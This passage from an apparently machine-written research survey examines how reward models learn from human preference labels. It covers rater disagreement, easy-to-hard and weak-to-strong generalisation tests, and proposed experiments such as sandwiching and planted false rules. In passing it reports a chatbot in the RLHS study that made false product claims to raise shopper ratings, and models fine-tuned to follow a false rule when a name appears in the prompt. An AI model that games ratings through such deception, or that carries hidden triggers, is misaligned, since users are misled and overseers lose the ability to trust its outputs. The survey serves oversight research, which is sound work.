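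A loss of 2.8 points is small, especially since training labellers agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time. But all five groups came from one pool of contractors, who had passed the same screening test. It favoured people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful responses. The contractors also worked from the same instructions and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. The result therefore shows that the reward model didn't depend heavily on particular individuals, but it is weak evidence about people with different training or values.

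Ouyang and colleagues also hired labellers from the same firms who had not taken the screening test. These labellers preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as strongly as the original labellers did. This result also compares whole models, and MultiPref shows that the order of models can stay the same while many individual labels change.

OpenAI told labellers to put helpfulness to the user first when they produced training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The two priorities can favour opposite responses when a user asks for something harmful. OpenAI therefore judged the finished language model by a different rule from the one the reward model had learned. The five-group test presumably used only training labels, so its 2.8 points wouldn't include the effect of the change in instructions. To measure that effect, the same labellers would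 have had to judge the same responses under both sets of instructions.

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, give a rough indication of how often a new set of rules might change labels. They had GPT-4o judge existing comparisons by 21 written principles, one at a time, and selected the pairs where at least one principle favoured a response and none favoured the other. The original human label went against the principles on 28.9% of such pairs in Anthropic's harmlessness data and on 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. These figures combine the effect of new rules with errors by GPT-4o and noise in the human labels. The noise may be considerable, since reward models trained on Anthropic's data went against the principles on only 21% to 23% of the pairs, probably because training averages out some of the raters' random choices.

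### The same prompts in five countries

Screened contractors at one company probably differ less than people in different countries. PRISM, the international dataset behind the earlier country results, can't show how often people in different countries disagree about the same responses, because each participant rated their own conversations. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* by surveying 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

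Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for productivity tips, and chose one of four responses to each. One response was a language model's default answer. Two reflected opposite values, such as traditional and secular ones, and the fourth balanced the two. Professional translators put the prompts and responses into the other languages.

When choices of the default answer were excluded, preferences varied widely within each country, but their distribution was much the same in all five. Zhang, Milli and colleagues had mainly used two value dimensions that explain much of the difference between countries in the World Values Survey. Their result is good evidence that national differences in answers about religion or abortion need not carry over to everyday requests.

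People chose the default answer 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. If these rates applied to every prompt, an American and an Indian would disagree 53.3% of the time about whether to choose the default, compared with 47.6% for two Americans and 45.5% for two Indians. The disagreement rate between the two countries is only 6.8 percentage points above the average rate within them, yet most Americans chose the default and most Indians did not.

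Careless answers are unlikely to explain this gap. Someone choosing at random would pick the default a quarter of the time, so if Indian and American tastes were the same, over 70% of the Indian participants would have had to choose at random to produce it. Translation may explain part of the gap, because half of the Indian participants read the responses in Hindi.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues then built the Community Alignment dataset, with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people from the same countries. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same set of responses, so the majority choice depends much less on which raters happened to be picked than it does in MultiPref. Researchers can use these prompts to measure disagreement within a pool precisely, and to compare countries where the same prompt exists in translation. The instructions were in English, so all the raters knew some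 English and may be more alike than their countries' populations. The instructions also told raters to follow only their personal opinion, whereas InstructGPT's labellers had to work out what the user wanted. Personal opinions probably vary more than guesses about what someone else wants.

The rate of disagreement also depends on which responses people compare. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues sampled four responses from a language model in the ordinary way, only 15% of the sets, on average, included one that expressed traditional values. Asking a model to write four responses reflecting diverse values raised this to 60%. People with different values have little to disagree about if the responses are nearly the same, so relabelling ordinary responses can miss differences that would appear if a policy produced more varied ones. The researchers used the second method for Community Alignment,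 so disagreement there is probably higher than on typical chatbot responses.

### Disagreement among experts and over time

Developers who hire experts still have to decide which experts to follow. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) adds to the evidence of disagreement from MultiPref with a study of nine experts who scored business proposals on qualities such as innovativeness and market size. A language model with no information about the experts matched one expert's scores 34% of the time and another's only 2% of the time, which suggests that the two experts used the scale very differently.

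Lin, Hirota and colleagues also asked the experts to write down their criteria. When they edited the model to imitate an expert, adding these criteria to the expert's background made the model less accurate for seven of the nine experts. They tried only one editing method on one fairly small model, but the result suggests the written criteria captured only part of how the experts judged. The same may be true of the guidelines developers rely on to keep raters' judgements constant.

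About three months later, the experts rescored some of the proposals. Of these scores, 37.5% stayed the same, 37.5% rose by one point and 25% fell by one point. All three percentages are multiples of 12.5%, so there may have been as few as eight scores. Increases and decreases were also nearly balanced, as we would expect if the experts were randomly inconsistent, so this is weak evidence that their standards had changed.

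The longest interval between ratings in any comparable test seems to be six months. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one person rated a set of images twice, that far apart, and the two sets of scores had a weighted kappa of 0.54. Most changes were to a neighbouring score, and the paper suggests that the rater may have become more critical with experience. One rater is too few to show how common such a change would be.

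No published study appears to have had people relabel the same preference comparisons years later. The Chatbot Arena trend covers more than a year, but voters there judged new responses from unchanged models. Anthropic's comparisons date from 2022, so researchers could now have a sample of them judged again. The original raters would be best, because using new ones would change the rater pool as well as the date.

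## Do tests with known answers predict behaviour on cases raters cannot judge?

Asking people to judge old comparisons again would show whether their choices have changed, but it would not show which choice is right in cases they cannot judge. Researchers usually predict how reward models will behave on such cases by analogy. They train a reward model on easy problems and test it on hard ones whose answers they know. If the model ranks responses to the hard problems correctly, it may also do so where nobody knows the answer.

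Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, compare tests with known answers to the wind tunnels engineers use to assess aircraft parts. They suggest that developers could train reward models only on examples that people can label with confidence, and rely on the models to generalise to examples that people cannot. The tests would show which training methods make good generalisation more likely.

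The argument depends on four assumptions. The labels on the easy problems have to be correct. The model has to have learned enough to distinguish good responses from bad ones on cases raters cannot judge, as it does on the hard test problems. The rule it has learned also has to keep matching the target standard. This is difficult to check, because a model that predicts raters' beliefs will pass any test on which the raters would have been right. Finally, the reward model has to stay accurate while developers train a policy against it, even though that training produces responses unlike those in any fixed test set.

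### GENIES

Clymer and colleagues built 69 distribution shifts, each pairing a training dataset with a different test dataset. Their main reward model was LLaMA-30B, which is far weaker than current models, so its scores are mainly of historical interest. Six of their eight categories contain shifts they call extreme, in which the test data looks very different from the training data. For example, they trained a reward model to judge answers to Python problems and tested it on US history. In another shift, they trained the model to tell code with one bug from code with four or more, then tested it on ranking better code.

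A reward model might do badly on Spanish prompts just because it knows little Spanish. To allow for this, Clymer and colleagues divide its accuracy by an estimate of what it is capable of:

$$\text{elicitation} = \frac{\text{accuracy on the test task after training on the source task}}{\text{accuracy on the test task after training on the test task}}.$$

After training on Python, the model was 84% accurate on US history (90% according to one caption), and elicitation was 87%, which implies a capability of about 97%. After training on easy Raven puzzles, which involve completing a pattern, it scored 75% on much harder ones, a figure the paper reports as accuracy in one place and elicitation in another. Elicitation was 96% when the test used a version of Python with altered syntax.

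These results seem to support the analogy, but the other two categories contain "probing" shifts, which test for particular ways of going wrong. In one of them, the prompt offers the responder $100 or some other reward for disobeying the instruction. The paper reports these results for models trained on a single narrow task:

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 58.8% | 93.9% |
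| Python code | Science questions that ask for a wrong answer | 42.4% | 95.2% |
| Mathematics | Instructions with a reward for disobeying | 45.6% | 91.9% |
| Raven puzzles | Trick questions with a tempting wrong answer | 13.2% | 100% |
| Raven puzzles | Prompts that tempt the model to mimic the user | 94.4% | 96.8% |

The model trained on Python did well on US history but did little better than chance on common misconceptions. The model trained on Raven puzzles resisted mimicry, but on the trick questions it usually preferred the human-like mistake.

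Clymer and colleagues then selected 15 shifts, nine extreme and six probing, as a benchmark. The best method they tested, Mass Mean Shift, compares the model's internal representation of a response with its average representations of good and bad responses. Even this method performed near or below chance on six of the 15 shifts. The researchers deliberately chose shifts that ordinary fine-tuning handled badly, so this result doesn't estimate how often reward models fail. Without a shift, fine-tuning was more accurate than Mass Mean Shift, at 94% against 86%, so a developer choosing between them by ordinary test accuracy would have picked the method that generalised less well across the benchmark.

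Clymer and colleagues compared the models' choices with a baseline that always picks the response with lower perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. After fine-tuning, LLaMA-30B's choices matched this baseline on 70% of test examples and the correct labels on only 66%. Clymer and colleagues suggest that models more readily learn features that are common in internet text, such as an agreeable persona, though they call their evidence for this weak. They doubt that the models learned to favour predictable responses because those were usually better in training, since models trained on data where this shortcut worked well were only slightly more likely to share the baseline's mistakes.

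If this is right, reward models may tend towards what people typically write, including common mistakes. Larger models did not reliably fix this. Between 3 and 30 billion parameters, accuracy rose with model size on the extreme shifts but did not rise on average on the probing ones.

### Tests that separate two rules

The extreme shifts mostly measure coverage, while the probing shifts can show which rule the reward model has learned. To build a probing shift, researchers choose two rules that agree on the training data but disagree on the test data.

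In the simplest example from GENIES, the better response was always the shorter one in training and always the longer one in the test. "Prefer the better response" and "prefer the shorter response" therefore fit the training labels equally well. The published scores imply that the fine-tuned model got almost every test pair wrong, while Mass Mean Shift got about 60% right. To score near zero, the fine-tuned model must have followed something very close to "prefer the shorter response", whereas a score of 50% could have meant that it followed no consistent rule.

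Ordinary tests can hide this difference. Suppose a reward model applies whichever rule it has learned correctly on 90% of pairs, and let $d$ be the share of test pairs on which the two rules disagree. If the model learned the intended rule, its accuracy is 90%. If it learned the rival rule, its accuracy is

$$(1-d)\times 90\% + d \times 10\% = 90\% - 80\%\times d.$$

The two accuracies are 90% and 88.4% when $d$ is 2%, and 90% and 10% when $d$ is 100%. In the first case, anyone who saw the lower figure would probably blame unfamiliar inputs for it.

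This kind of test keeps the labels fixed, so it cannot measure preference shift. But on cases raters cannot judge, the main uncertainty is which of two unchanging rules the model has learned, and a test on which the rules give different answers provides direct evidence about that. The trick questions come closest to the problem in the latent-knowledge argument, because the correct answer differs from the one many people would believe.

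Passing a test with known answers rules out only the alternative explanations of a reward model's behaviour that the test's designers thought of. It cannot rule out that the model prefers whatever the best-informed tester believes, because that preference matches the truth wherever the testers know the answer.

Developers also cannot easily repair a failure on cases raters cannot judge. In GENIES, adding six examples from the test task to about 650 training examples was often enough to change how the model generalised, but developers do not have even six labels they can trust for unjudgeable cases. The length rule was harder to change and persisted even when a tenth of the training examples contradicted it.

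### From easy problems to hard ones

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, report some of the most encouraging results. They gave language models a few easy questions with answers, tested them on hard questions, and compared the result with two others: the same model with hard examples and the same model with none. Their measure is

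$$\text{supervision gap recovered} = \frac{\text{easy} - \text{none}}{\text{hard} - \text{none}},$$

where each term is accuracy on the hard questions. If a model scores 40% with no examples, 47% with easy ones and 50% with hard ones, it has recovered 70% of the gap.

Across four datasets and several definitions of difficulty, models usually recovered between 70% and 100%. Easy examples could work better than hard ones if people mislabelled 10% of the easy questions and 20% of the hard ones. Recovery fell somewhat when the jump in difficulty was very large. On college-level science and mathematics questions, it was 74% with examples from eighth-grade science and 57% with examples from third grade.

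Hase and colleagues think the examples draw out knowledge the model already has. This fits the analogy, and the results do exclude some bad rules, such as answering as a typical eight-year-old would, which would do poorly on college physics. But a model that imitated the author of a physics textbook would do well, so the results don't exclude all imitation of people. Correct answers to hard questions on which most experts choose the same wrong answer would be better support. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to questions that no amount of human effort can settle, and that the models may have seen the test questions in pretraining. They also tested question-answering models, not reward models.

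Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had less success with chess. They fine-tuned models from the GPT-4 family on easy puzzles, which improved average performance across all puzzles. On the hardest puzzles, the models did about as well as without fine-tuning, or slightly worse. The pretraining data contained games people had played, not the best moves, so the models may have had less relevant knowledge to draw out.

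For reward models, the main evidence is *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024). Sun, Yu and colleagues trained reward models on solutions to competition mathematics problems of levels 1 to 3, then used them to score solutions to problems of levels 4 and 5. Most of the reward models judged each step of a solution separately. When the language model generated many solutions to a problem, weighting its answers by the reward scores worked better than a majority vote, especially on the harder problems. For code, a reward model trained on introductory problems chose the best of 16 programs, which raised the share of interview-level problems that the larger model solved completely from 3.3% to 10.7%.

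Reinforcement learning against the same kind of reward model helped much less on hard problems:

| Starting data and method | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| PRM800K, before reinforcement learning | 28.2% | 12.2% |
| PRM800K, PPO on all problems | 45.4% | 14.9% |
| MetaMath, before reinforcement learning | 44.1% | 14.9% |
| MetaMath, PPO on all problems | 53.8% | 16.0% |
| MetaMath, iterative DPO on all problems | 49.6% | 10.7% |

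With PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, the model solved about seven more of the test set's roughly 270 hard problems in one case and about three more in the other. With DPO, it finished below its starting point on hard problems, although the same method reached 16.0% when it trained only on easy ones. The policy may have exploited the reward model's errors on hard solutions, but this explanation is uncertain because PPO with comparable rewards did not cause a decline.

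Sun and colleagues provide fairly good evidence that a reward model can pick out better solutions to problems harder than those it trained on. There is much less evidence that its scores remain a good guide once a policy trains on them. To support the analogy, correctness on hard problems would have to keep rising with the reward as training continued.

### From weak supervisors to strong models

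Burns and colleagues mainly studied weak-to-strong tests, in which a small model, standing in for people, labels cases of every difficulty, with many errors, and a larger model learns from those labels. In easy-to-hard tests, the training labels are correct but cover only easy cases. Burns and colleagues call easy-to-hard generalisation "a classic covariate shift problem" and place their main experiments closer to concept shift and noisy labels. In those experiments, the rule behind the training labels differs from the rule used for testing, as it does when raters label comparisons they cannot judge.

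A measure similar to the one for easy training data divides the student's gain over its weak teacher by the gain it would have made with correct labels. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically achieved about half of that possible gain when a GPT-2-level model supervised it. It achieved nearly 80% when Burns and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewards the student for confident predictions, even when they contradict its teacher.

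Results for reward models were much worse. With the comparisons OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, students recovered only about 10% of the gap. If the teacher were 60% accurate and a student trained on the original labels 70%, a student trained on the teacher's labels would reach 61%. First training the student to predict the text of the responses, without using the preferences, raised recovery by 10 to 20 percentage points. Stopping training at the best moment as well brought recovery to between 30% and 40%. Burns and colleagues describe this stopping as cheating because choosing the moment required the original labels, which developers wouldn't have for cases raters cannot judge.

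The "correct" labels for these comparisons were human raters' choices, so even full recovery would only have shown that a student can learn what people prefer from a small model's guesses. To get evidence about cases raters cannot judge, researchers would need comparisons where they know which response is correct and typical raters choose the other one.

### Supervisors on unfamiliar ground

Burns and colleagues drew the teacher's and the student's training data from the same source. But people who supervise an advanced AI system may also have to judge material unlike anything they know. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, therefore trained the weak teachers on one distribution and had them label data from another. On ImageNet-C, a benchmark of photographs with 19 types of corruption, the student was less accurate than its teacher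 on 11 of them.

The proposed remedy, RAVEN, trains a student model using several weak teachers. The student starts with the examples on which all the teachers agree, then learns how much weight to give each teacher. It usually gives the most weight to the most accurate teacher, even though it has no access to correct labels.

Jeon and colleagues also trained weak models on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and had them label its harmlessness comparisons. They used these labels to train a larger language model with DPO and had GPT-4o judge its responses. The larger model recovered 21.8% of the gap with labels from one weak model, 40.6% with an equal mix of three and 58.9% with RAVEN. With one weak model and no shift, it recovered 23.3%, so the shift appears to have done little harm, although the larger model had three times as many training examples under the shift. Helpfulness and harmlessness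 labels also follow different criteria, so the shift changed the labelling rule along with the prompts. Le and colleagues' tests of weak-to-strong reward models across datasets have the same problem.

RAVEN might work less well with human raters. In most of the experiments, including those on preferences, the weak teachers differed only in their random seed, and Jeon and colleagues note that this may not capture the diversity of human annotators. When only one teacher errs, its disagreement with the others exposes the error. But if all the raters trust a confident tone, they will agree on a wrong response that sounds confident, and RAVEN would treat that comparison as easy and train on it first. The method would have to work with teachers who share a mistake before it could support the analogy between weak teachers and human raters.

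More recent work suggests that success also depends on what the student already knows. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained reasoning models on very few problems, with partly wrong rewards, or with rewards derived from the model's own answers. Qwen models, which had strong pretraining in mathematics, improved on new mathematics problems after training on eight. On graph problems, which are rare in pretraining data, Qwen models did not learn well from partly wrong rewards. Llama models reached high training rewards sooner but mostly memorised the answers, often with reasoning that did not support them. One Llama model generalised well after further pretraining on mathematics and fine-tuning on worked reasoning.

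The models Rahman and colleagues tested were not reward models, but the result bears on the assumption that a model has learned enough to judge cases that raters cannot. Rahman and colleagues could check what their models had learned against known answers. For a case raters cannot judge, developers would have to use the model's pretraining and its performance on related problems to infer what it had learned.

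### Are a weak model's errors like people's?

The main objection to weak-to-strong tests, which Burns and colleagues raise themselves, is that small models and people may make different kinds of mistakes. Language models learn from so much human writing that future ones will probably be very good at predicting what a person would conclude, but they have no comparable training data for predicting a smaller model's errors. In the experiments, larger students reproduced fewer of their teacher's errors than smaller students did. This encouraging trend could reverse when the teachers are people.

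The kind of error matters even if the number of errors is the same, because a student can learn a bias that all the raters share, such as trust in a confident tone, but it can't learn random mistakes.

Training against the reward model makes shared errors more damaging. Suppose 1% of a policy's responses contain a flaw that the reward model rates above everything else. Only about 2% of random pairs include such a response, so the flaw barely affects pairwise accuracy. But if developers generate 100 responses and keep the highest-scoring one, they will choose a flawed response 63% of the time. Clymer and colleagues similarly say that a reward model used for training has to generalise well in the worst case, not just on average.

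One reply is that researchers can deliberately introduce the errors they are worried about. Burns and colleagues started with correct labels and flipped as many as a weak model would get wrong. In some versions they flipped labels at random, and in others they flipped those on the longest prompts or those on which a strong model was confidently correct. Performance recovery varied greatly between versions, although the labels were equally accurate. In a separate experiment with simple classifiers, students improved little on their teacher when they could reproduce its errors exactly, and much more when the errors were random.

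Burns and colleagues also made the weak model trivial to imitate by adding its opinion to every prompt. Recovery fell from about 20% to almost zero with ordinary training, and from about 80% to 5% with the confidence term. The reply therefore succeeds as a defence of the method, because researchers can vary the structure of the errors and measure the effect. But the results so far make the objection look more serious, because students did worst in the condition that Burns and colleagues consider most like the future one.

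Prompts that contain the teacher's opinion are an extreme case, and flipping the labels on long prompts imitates human bias only crudely. More realistic errors would have to come from people. One possible source is the wrong answers that evaluators accepted in Wen and colleagues' reading and programming tasks, where the correct answers are known.

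## Experiments that could detect preference shift where raters cannot judge

Wen and colleagues could identify the wrong answers that fooled their evaluators because they knew the correct ones. Researchers can create the same advantage by giving some raters less time or knowledge than others, then checking whether a reward model trained on the less informed raters' choices repeats their mistakes. Because labels change when raters learn more, this is a relabelling experiment, and it can measure preference shift that fixed-label experiments miss.

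Researchers have run parts of six such designs, though rarely on reward models:

| Design | What changes | What stays fixed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed inputs and raters | Inputs and rater pool, in all four combinations | The reward model | Run in part |
| Sandwiching | What the raters know | The comparisons | Run on question answering, without a reward model |
| Planted false rule | The rule behind some of the labels | The inputs | Run on language models |
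| Later or machine-checked answers | When and how the label is obtained | The responses | Run with simulated outcomes; forecasts and proofs are proposals |
| Relabelling after study or help | The raters' information | The raters and the comparisons | Run in part |
| Yearly relabelling | The date | The comparisons and instructions | Proposal; run over shorter periods |

### Crossing old and new inputs with old and new raters

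In a crossed design, researchers train one reward model and test it on old and new inputs, with both the old and the new raters labelling each set. The example of easy and hard inputs gives all four accuracies:

| | Old raters | New raters | Effect of new raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old inputs | 84% | 77.2% | −6.8 points |
| New inputs | 66% | 62.8% | −3.2 points |
| Effect of new inputs | −18 points | −14.4 points | |

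On average, the new inputs lower the score by 16.2 points and the new raters lower it by 5. The effect of the new raters is 3.6 points smaller on the new inputs than on the old ones, a difference statisticians call an interaction. In this example, the two pools of raters disagree on exactly 10% of comparisons in both sets, so the smaller effect does not mean that they disagree less about the new inputs.

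The 3.6 points are pure arithmetic. If a new pool reverses a random share $r$ of the labels, an accuracy of $a$ becomes

$$a(1-r) + (1-a)r = r + (1-2r)\,a.$$

Every difference between two accuracies is therefore multiplied by $1-2r$. If $r$ is 10%, the 18-point effect of the inputs shrinks by a fifth, or 3.6 points. Researchers can measure $r$ by comparing the two pools' labels directly, then calculate the interaction that random reversals would produce. They can then treat only a departure from that figure as a sign that disagreement depends on the kind of input or on the reward model's errors.

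The design assumes that both pools judge the same comparisons under the same instructions. It measures how much the choice of pool affects accuracy, but does not show which pool is right.

Published tests come close to this design. *PerceptUI* (2026), a system that predicts people's judgements of user interfaces, was less accurate on unseen questions and on unseen participants, and least accurate when both were new. Separate effects of new questions and new participants would produce that pattern without an interaction between them. *LoRe* (2025), a method for personalised reward models, measures accuracy on new response pairs separately for users in its training data and for new users. These results fill in the lower row of the table. In both cases, the new people were individuals held out of a study, and they may resemble the other participants more than a new population would.

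### Training on limited raters and testing against informed ones

Ajeya Cotra proposed a design called sandwiching in 2021. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than typical people but less capable than experts. Non-experts then try to get the model to do the task reliably without help from the experts, who only assess the result. To apply this design to reward models, researchers would train a reward model on the non-experts' choices and test it against the experts' choices on the same comparisons.

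Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version. Participants answered specialised exam questions, or questions about a 5,000-word story that they had only five minutes to consult. They could talk to a language model with 52 billion parameters, which often made mistakes:

| Accuracy | Exam questions | Story questions |
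|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The study shows that some tasks have the required gap between non-experts and experts, and that an unreliable model can help people close part of it. The study is small, with 100 questions per condition and four participants per task. Bowman and colleagues removed a fifth participant from each group for doing too well alone. They also revealed the correct answer after each question, which supervisors of a more capable system could not do. They did not train a reward model, so the study leaves open whether one would have inherited the participants' mistakes.

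*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the idea to people who ask a model to write software but can't fully specify what they want or check the result. It proposes judging an oversight method by how closely non-experts using it can match what experts achieve.

Sandwiching assumes that the two groups differ only in what they know. MultiPref's experts and crowdworkers may also differ in taste, so a reward model that matches the crowdworkers' choices has not necessarily learned a mistake. Researchers can avoid this problem by recruiting raters from one pool and randomly giving each rater either five minutes with a document or as long as they need. The groups' tastes would then be the same on average, and any systematic difference in their choices would come from the extra time.

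The limited raters' error rate doesn't show how much harm their labels do. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves that, for linear learners with squared loss, a weak supervisor's value depends on which of its errors survive the student's learning process. Ranking supervisors by their own errors can therefore be badly misleading. The paper also proves that unlabelled data cannot reveal this value, although a limited set of correct labels can. These theorems don't cover real reward models, but researchers should probably still measure the harm by training the reward model and testing it on some informed labels.

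### Planting a known false rule

Researchers who plant a bias know exactly what it is and where it applies. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built 12 datasets in which every question has a correct label and a label produced by a false rule. In the addition dataset, the false rule accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. In another, the rule labels a review positive if it contains any word from a list of positive words. They fine-tuned eight language models on each dataset to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and to follow the false rule when it contains "Bob".

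They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to predict the correct answers in Alice's prompts, and tested them on Bob's. The best type of probe recovered 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful performance. When they trained the probes only on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest, the best type recovered about three quarters of the gap. It reached an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.53 for following Bob's rule and 0.87 for following the truth.

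Some results were weaker than the averages. On the harder test, the same type of probe recovered only 40% of the gap on science questions and 49% on subtraction. Results also depended on which layer the probe read. Activations in the middle layers usually tracked the truth, while those in later layers sometimes tracked what the model was about to say. A developer without correct labels for the hard cases would have to choose a layer by a rule fixed in advance, as Mallen and colleagues did.

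Researchers could test a reward model in a similar way. They would take comparisons whose correct labels they know and replace the labels on a chosen share of the hard ones with those of a simulated rater who always prefers the more confident response. After training the reward model on these labels, they would count how often it prefers a confident but wrong response in new pairs. By varying the share, they could learn how common the bias must be for the reward model to learn it and for a given test to detect it. If a test misses a planted bias that affects 10% of labels, a negative result from that test shouldn't reassure researchers that a natural bias of that size is absent.

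The design assumes that people's real errors are about as easy to learn as planted ones. In the quirky models, a name in the prompt indicated which rule to follow. Human labels carry no such marker, so a reward model would have to learn from the content where raters tend to go wrong. That could make the bias harder to learn, or harder to separate from the truth once learned.

### Using answers that arrive later or that a machine can check

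Raters can judge some comparisons only after a delay. A shopper, for example, can't tell whether a chatbot's advice is good until the product arrives. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied this situation with a language model playing the shopper. Only the chatbot could see the features of the three products. The shopper's true utility was 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product that lacked a required feature, and, for buying a suitable product, the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

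When the shopper rated the conversation immediately, satisfaction rose steadily during training while true utility fell below zero, so on average the shopper would have been better off buying nothing. One chatbot claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when none did. When the shopper rated the conversation after seeing a simulated outcome, satisfaction and utility rose together. Liang and colleagues also report that both improved in a study with human participants.

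The simulated outcomes can come from the AI system's own model of the world. The simulation doesn't take the chatbot's claims as input, so the chatbot can't improve its rating by exaggerating, but errors in the simulation could still favour the wrong advice. To measure how much later information changes preferences, researchers could ask each person to compare the same two conversations before and after learning the outcome, and count how many choices reverse.

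Forecasts would allow a similar test with real outcomes. Raters would choose between two forecasts of the same event, a reward model would learn from their choices, and researchers would score both forecasts once the outcome was known. The events would have to occur after the period covered by the reward model's training data. A single outcome is also a noisy label. If an event has an 80% chance of happening, a forecast of 80% is better than one of 60%, but one time in five the event doesn't happen and the worse forecast is closer. The test therefore needs many events and a scoring rule that gives honest probabilities the best average score.

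Formal proofs provide labels with much less noise. In October 2026, OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. It released a written version and one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Researchers could take written proofs of this kind, make copies in which one step is provably false, and give mathematicians from other fields an hour to choose between the original and the copy. A reward model trained on those choices could be scored against the known answers.

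This test assumes that the written proof matches the formal one, so someone has to check that it does. Researchers also need evidence that the altered step is false, because a proof that nobody has formalized in Lean may still be correct. Agreement among several language models would not be an adequate substitute. Yang and colleagues distinguish rewards based on something outside the model, such as the result of running a program or a formal check of a proof, from rewards based on a model's own certainty or the agreement of its answers. They warn that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors as it relies less on independent evidence.

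### Asking the same raters again after study or help

Raters could judge a set of comparisons, spend a day reading the relevant documents or working with an assistant, and then judge the same comparisons again. Because the same people supply both sets of labels, differences in taste between two pools of raters can't explain a change. The second set would show what these people prefer when they know more.

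Raters also change their answers for no apparent reason, as the participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did within three days. The experiment therefore needs a control group that waits equally long without studying. If 30% of answers change in the control group and 42% in the group that studies, most of the changes would probably have happened anyway. Comparing the two groups' final choices on each pair gives the best evidence, because random changes of mind largely cancel out within a group, while the effect of new information does not.

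Raters should not see their first answers. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), a study of people who mark errors in translations, had raters revise earlier annotations. They changed their own the least, other people's more and those of automatic systems the most. This might be because they still agreed with themselves or because they were reluctant to admit a mistake, and a researcher who shows raters their old choices can't tell which. Revision did let raters find errors that had been missed the first time.

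Bowman and colleagues came close to this design when they compared people answering questions with and without a model. But the participants answered different questions in the two conditions, so the study can't show which individual answers changed.

### Relabelling a fixed set every year

To measure change over time, researchers could have people judge a fixed set of comparisons under the same instructions every year. The closest study, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), covers only two weeks. Participants were asked up to ten times which of two patients should receive a kidney. The researchers varied the order of the patients and their characteristics, and mixed the repeated cases with dozens of others.

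In the larger of their two experiments, the 82 participants chose their own more frequent answer about 99% of the time in cases where almost everyone agreed, and 86% to 88% of the time in controversial cases. Two answers from the same person to the same controversial case will therefore differ up to about a quarter of the time. If a yearly study found that 25% of such answers had changed, that would not be evidence of a change in values. Researchers should have raters judge the set twice each year, about two weeks apart, and check whether answers differ more between years than within each year.

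Having the original raters relabel the data would show whether individuals change, but practice changes them too, as may have happened to the rater who scored images again after six months in *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers*. A fresh sample from the same population would not have had that practice, but its labels would combine changes of mind with changes in who belongs to the population. Using both groups would help separate these causes. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that preference datasets often record when a label was made but rarely the rater's workload, breaks or previous tasks. These conditions would all have to stay the same or at least be recorded.

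Existing data can't replace a yearly study. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the same person rarely rates the same output twice in widely used preference datasets. They found some repeats in PRISM. In one, a person gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model a score of 87, and later a 54. They attributed most of the inconsistencies they examined to people having no settled opinion or forming one on the spot, and only one to a genuine change of preference.

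A fixed set also becomes dated. By 2030, responses written in 2026 may look nothing like those of the models then in use, and a shift in preferences between two old responses may be weak evidence about preferences between new ones. Adding a new block of comparisons each year and keeping the old ones would solve this, but the number of comparisons to rate would grow every year.

### One protocol worked through

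A test that combines crossed raters with sandwiching could use a dataset like MultiPref, where two limited and two informed raters judged every pair. Researchers would train a reward model on only the limited raters' labels, then find the pairs on which the limited raters unanimously chose one response and the informed raters unanimously chose the other. They would measure the share of these pairs on which the model scores the limited raters' choice higher. This result would be hard to see in ordinary accuracy, because the two groups agree on most of the pairs where both have a clear preference.

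Few pairs qualify. By Jha's figures, MultiPref's 10,461 comparisons contain only about 265. With $n$ pairs and a share near one half, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{n}},$$

which is 6.0 points for 265 pairs. A reward model that sided with the limited raters on 55% of them could thus be showing no real tendency at all. With 400 pairs the margin is 4.9 points, but finding that many at the same rate takes about 15,800 comparisons and, at four raters each, some 63,000 judgements. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true share of 55%, researchers would need about 780 qualifying pairs and nearly 31,000 comparisons. A true share of 60% would need only about 195 pairs, fewer than MultiPref already contains.

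A reward model must be tested on qualifying pairs that were not in its training data. Setting aside a tenth of MultiPref for testing would provide only about 26 of the 265 qualifying pairs. Researchers can test on all 265 by splitting the dataset into five parts and training five reward models, each on a different four parts, then testing each model on the part left out of its training.

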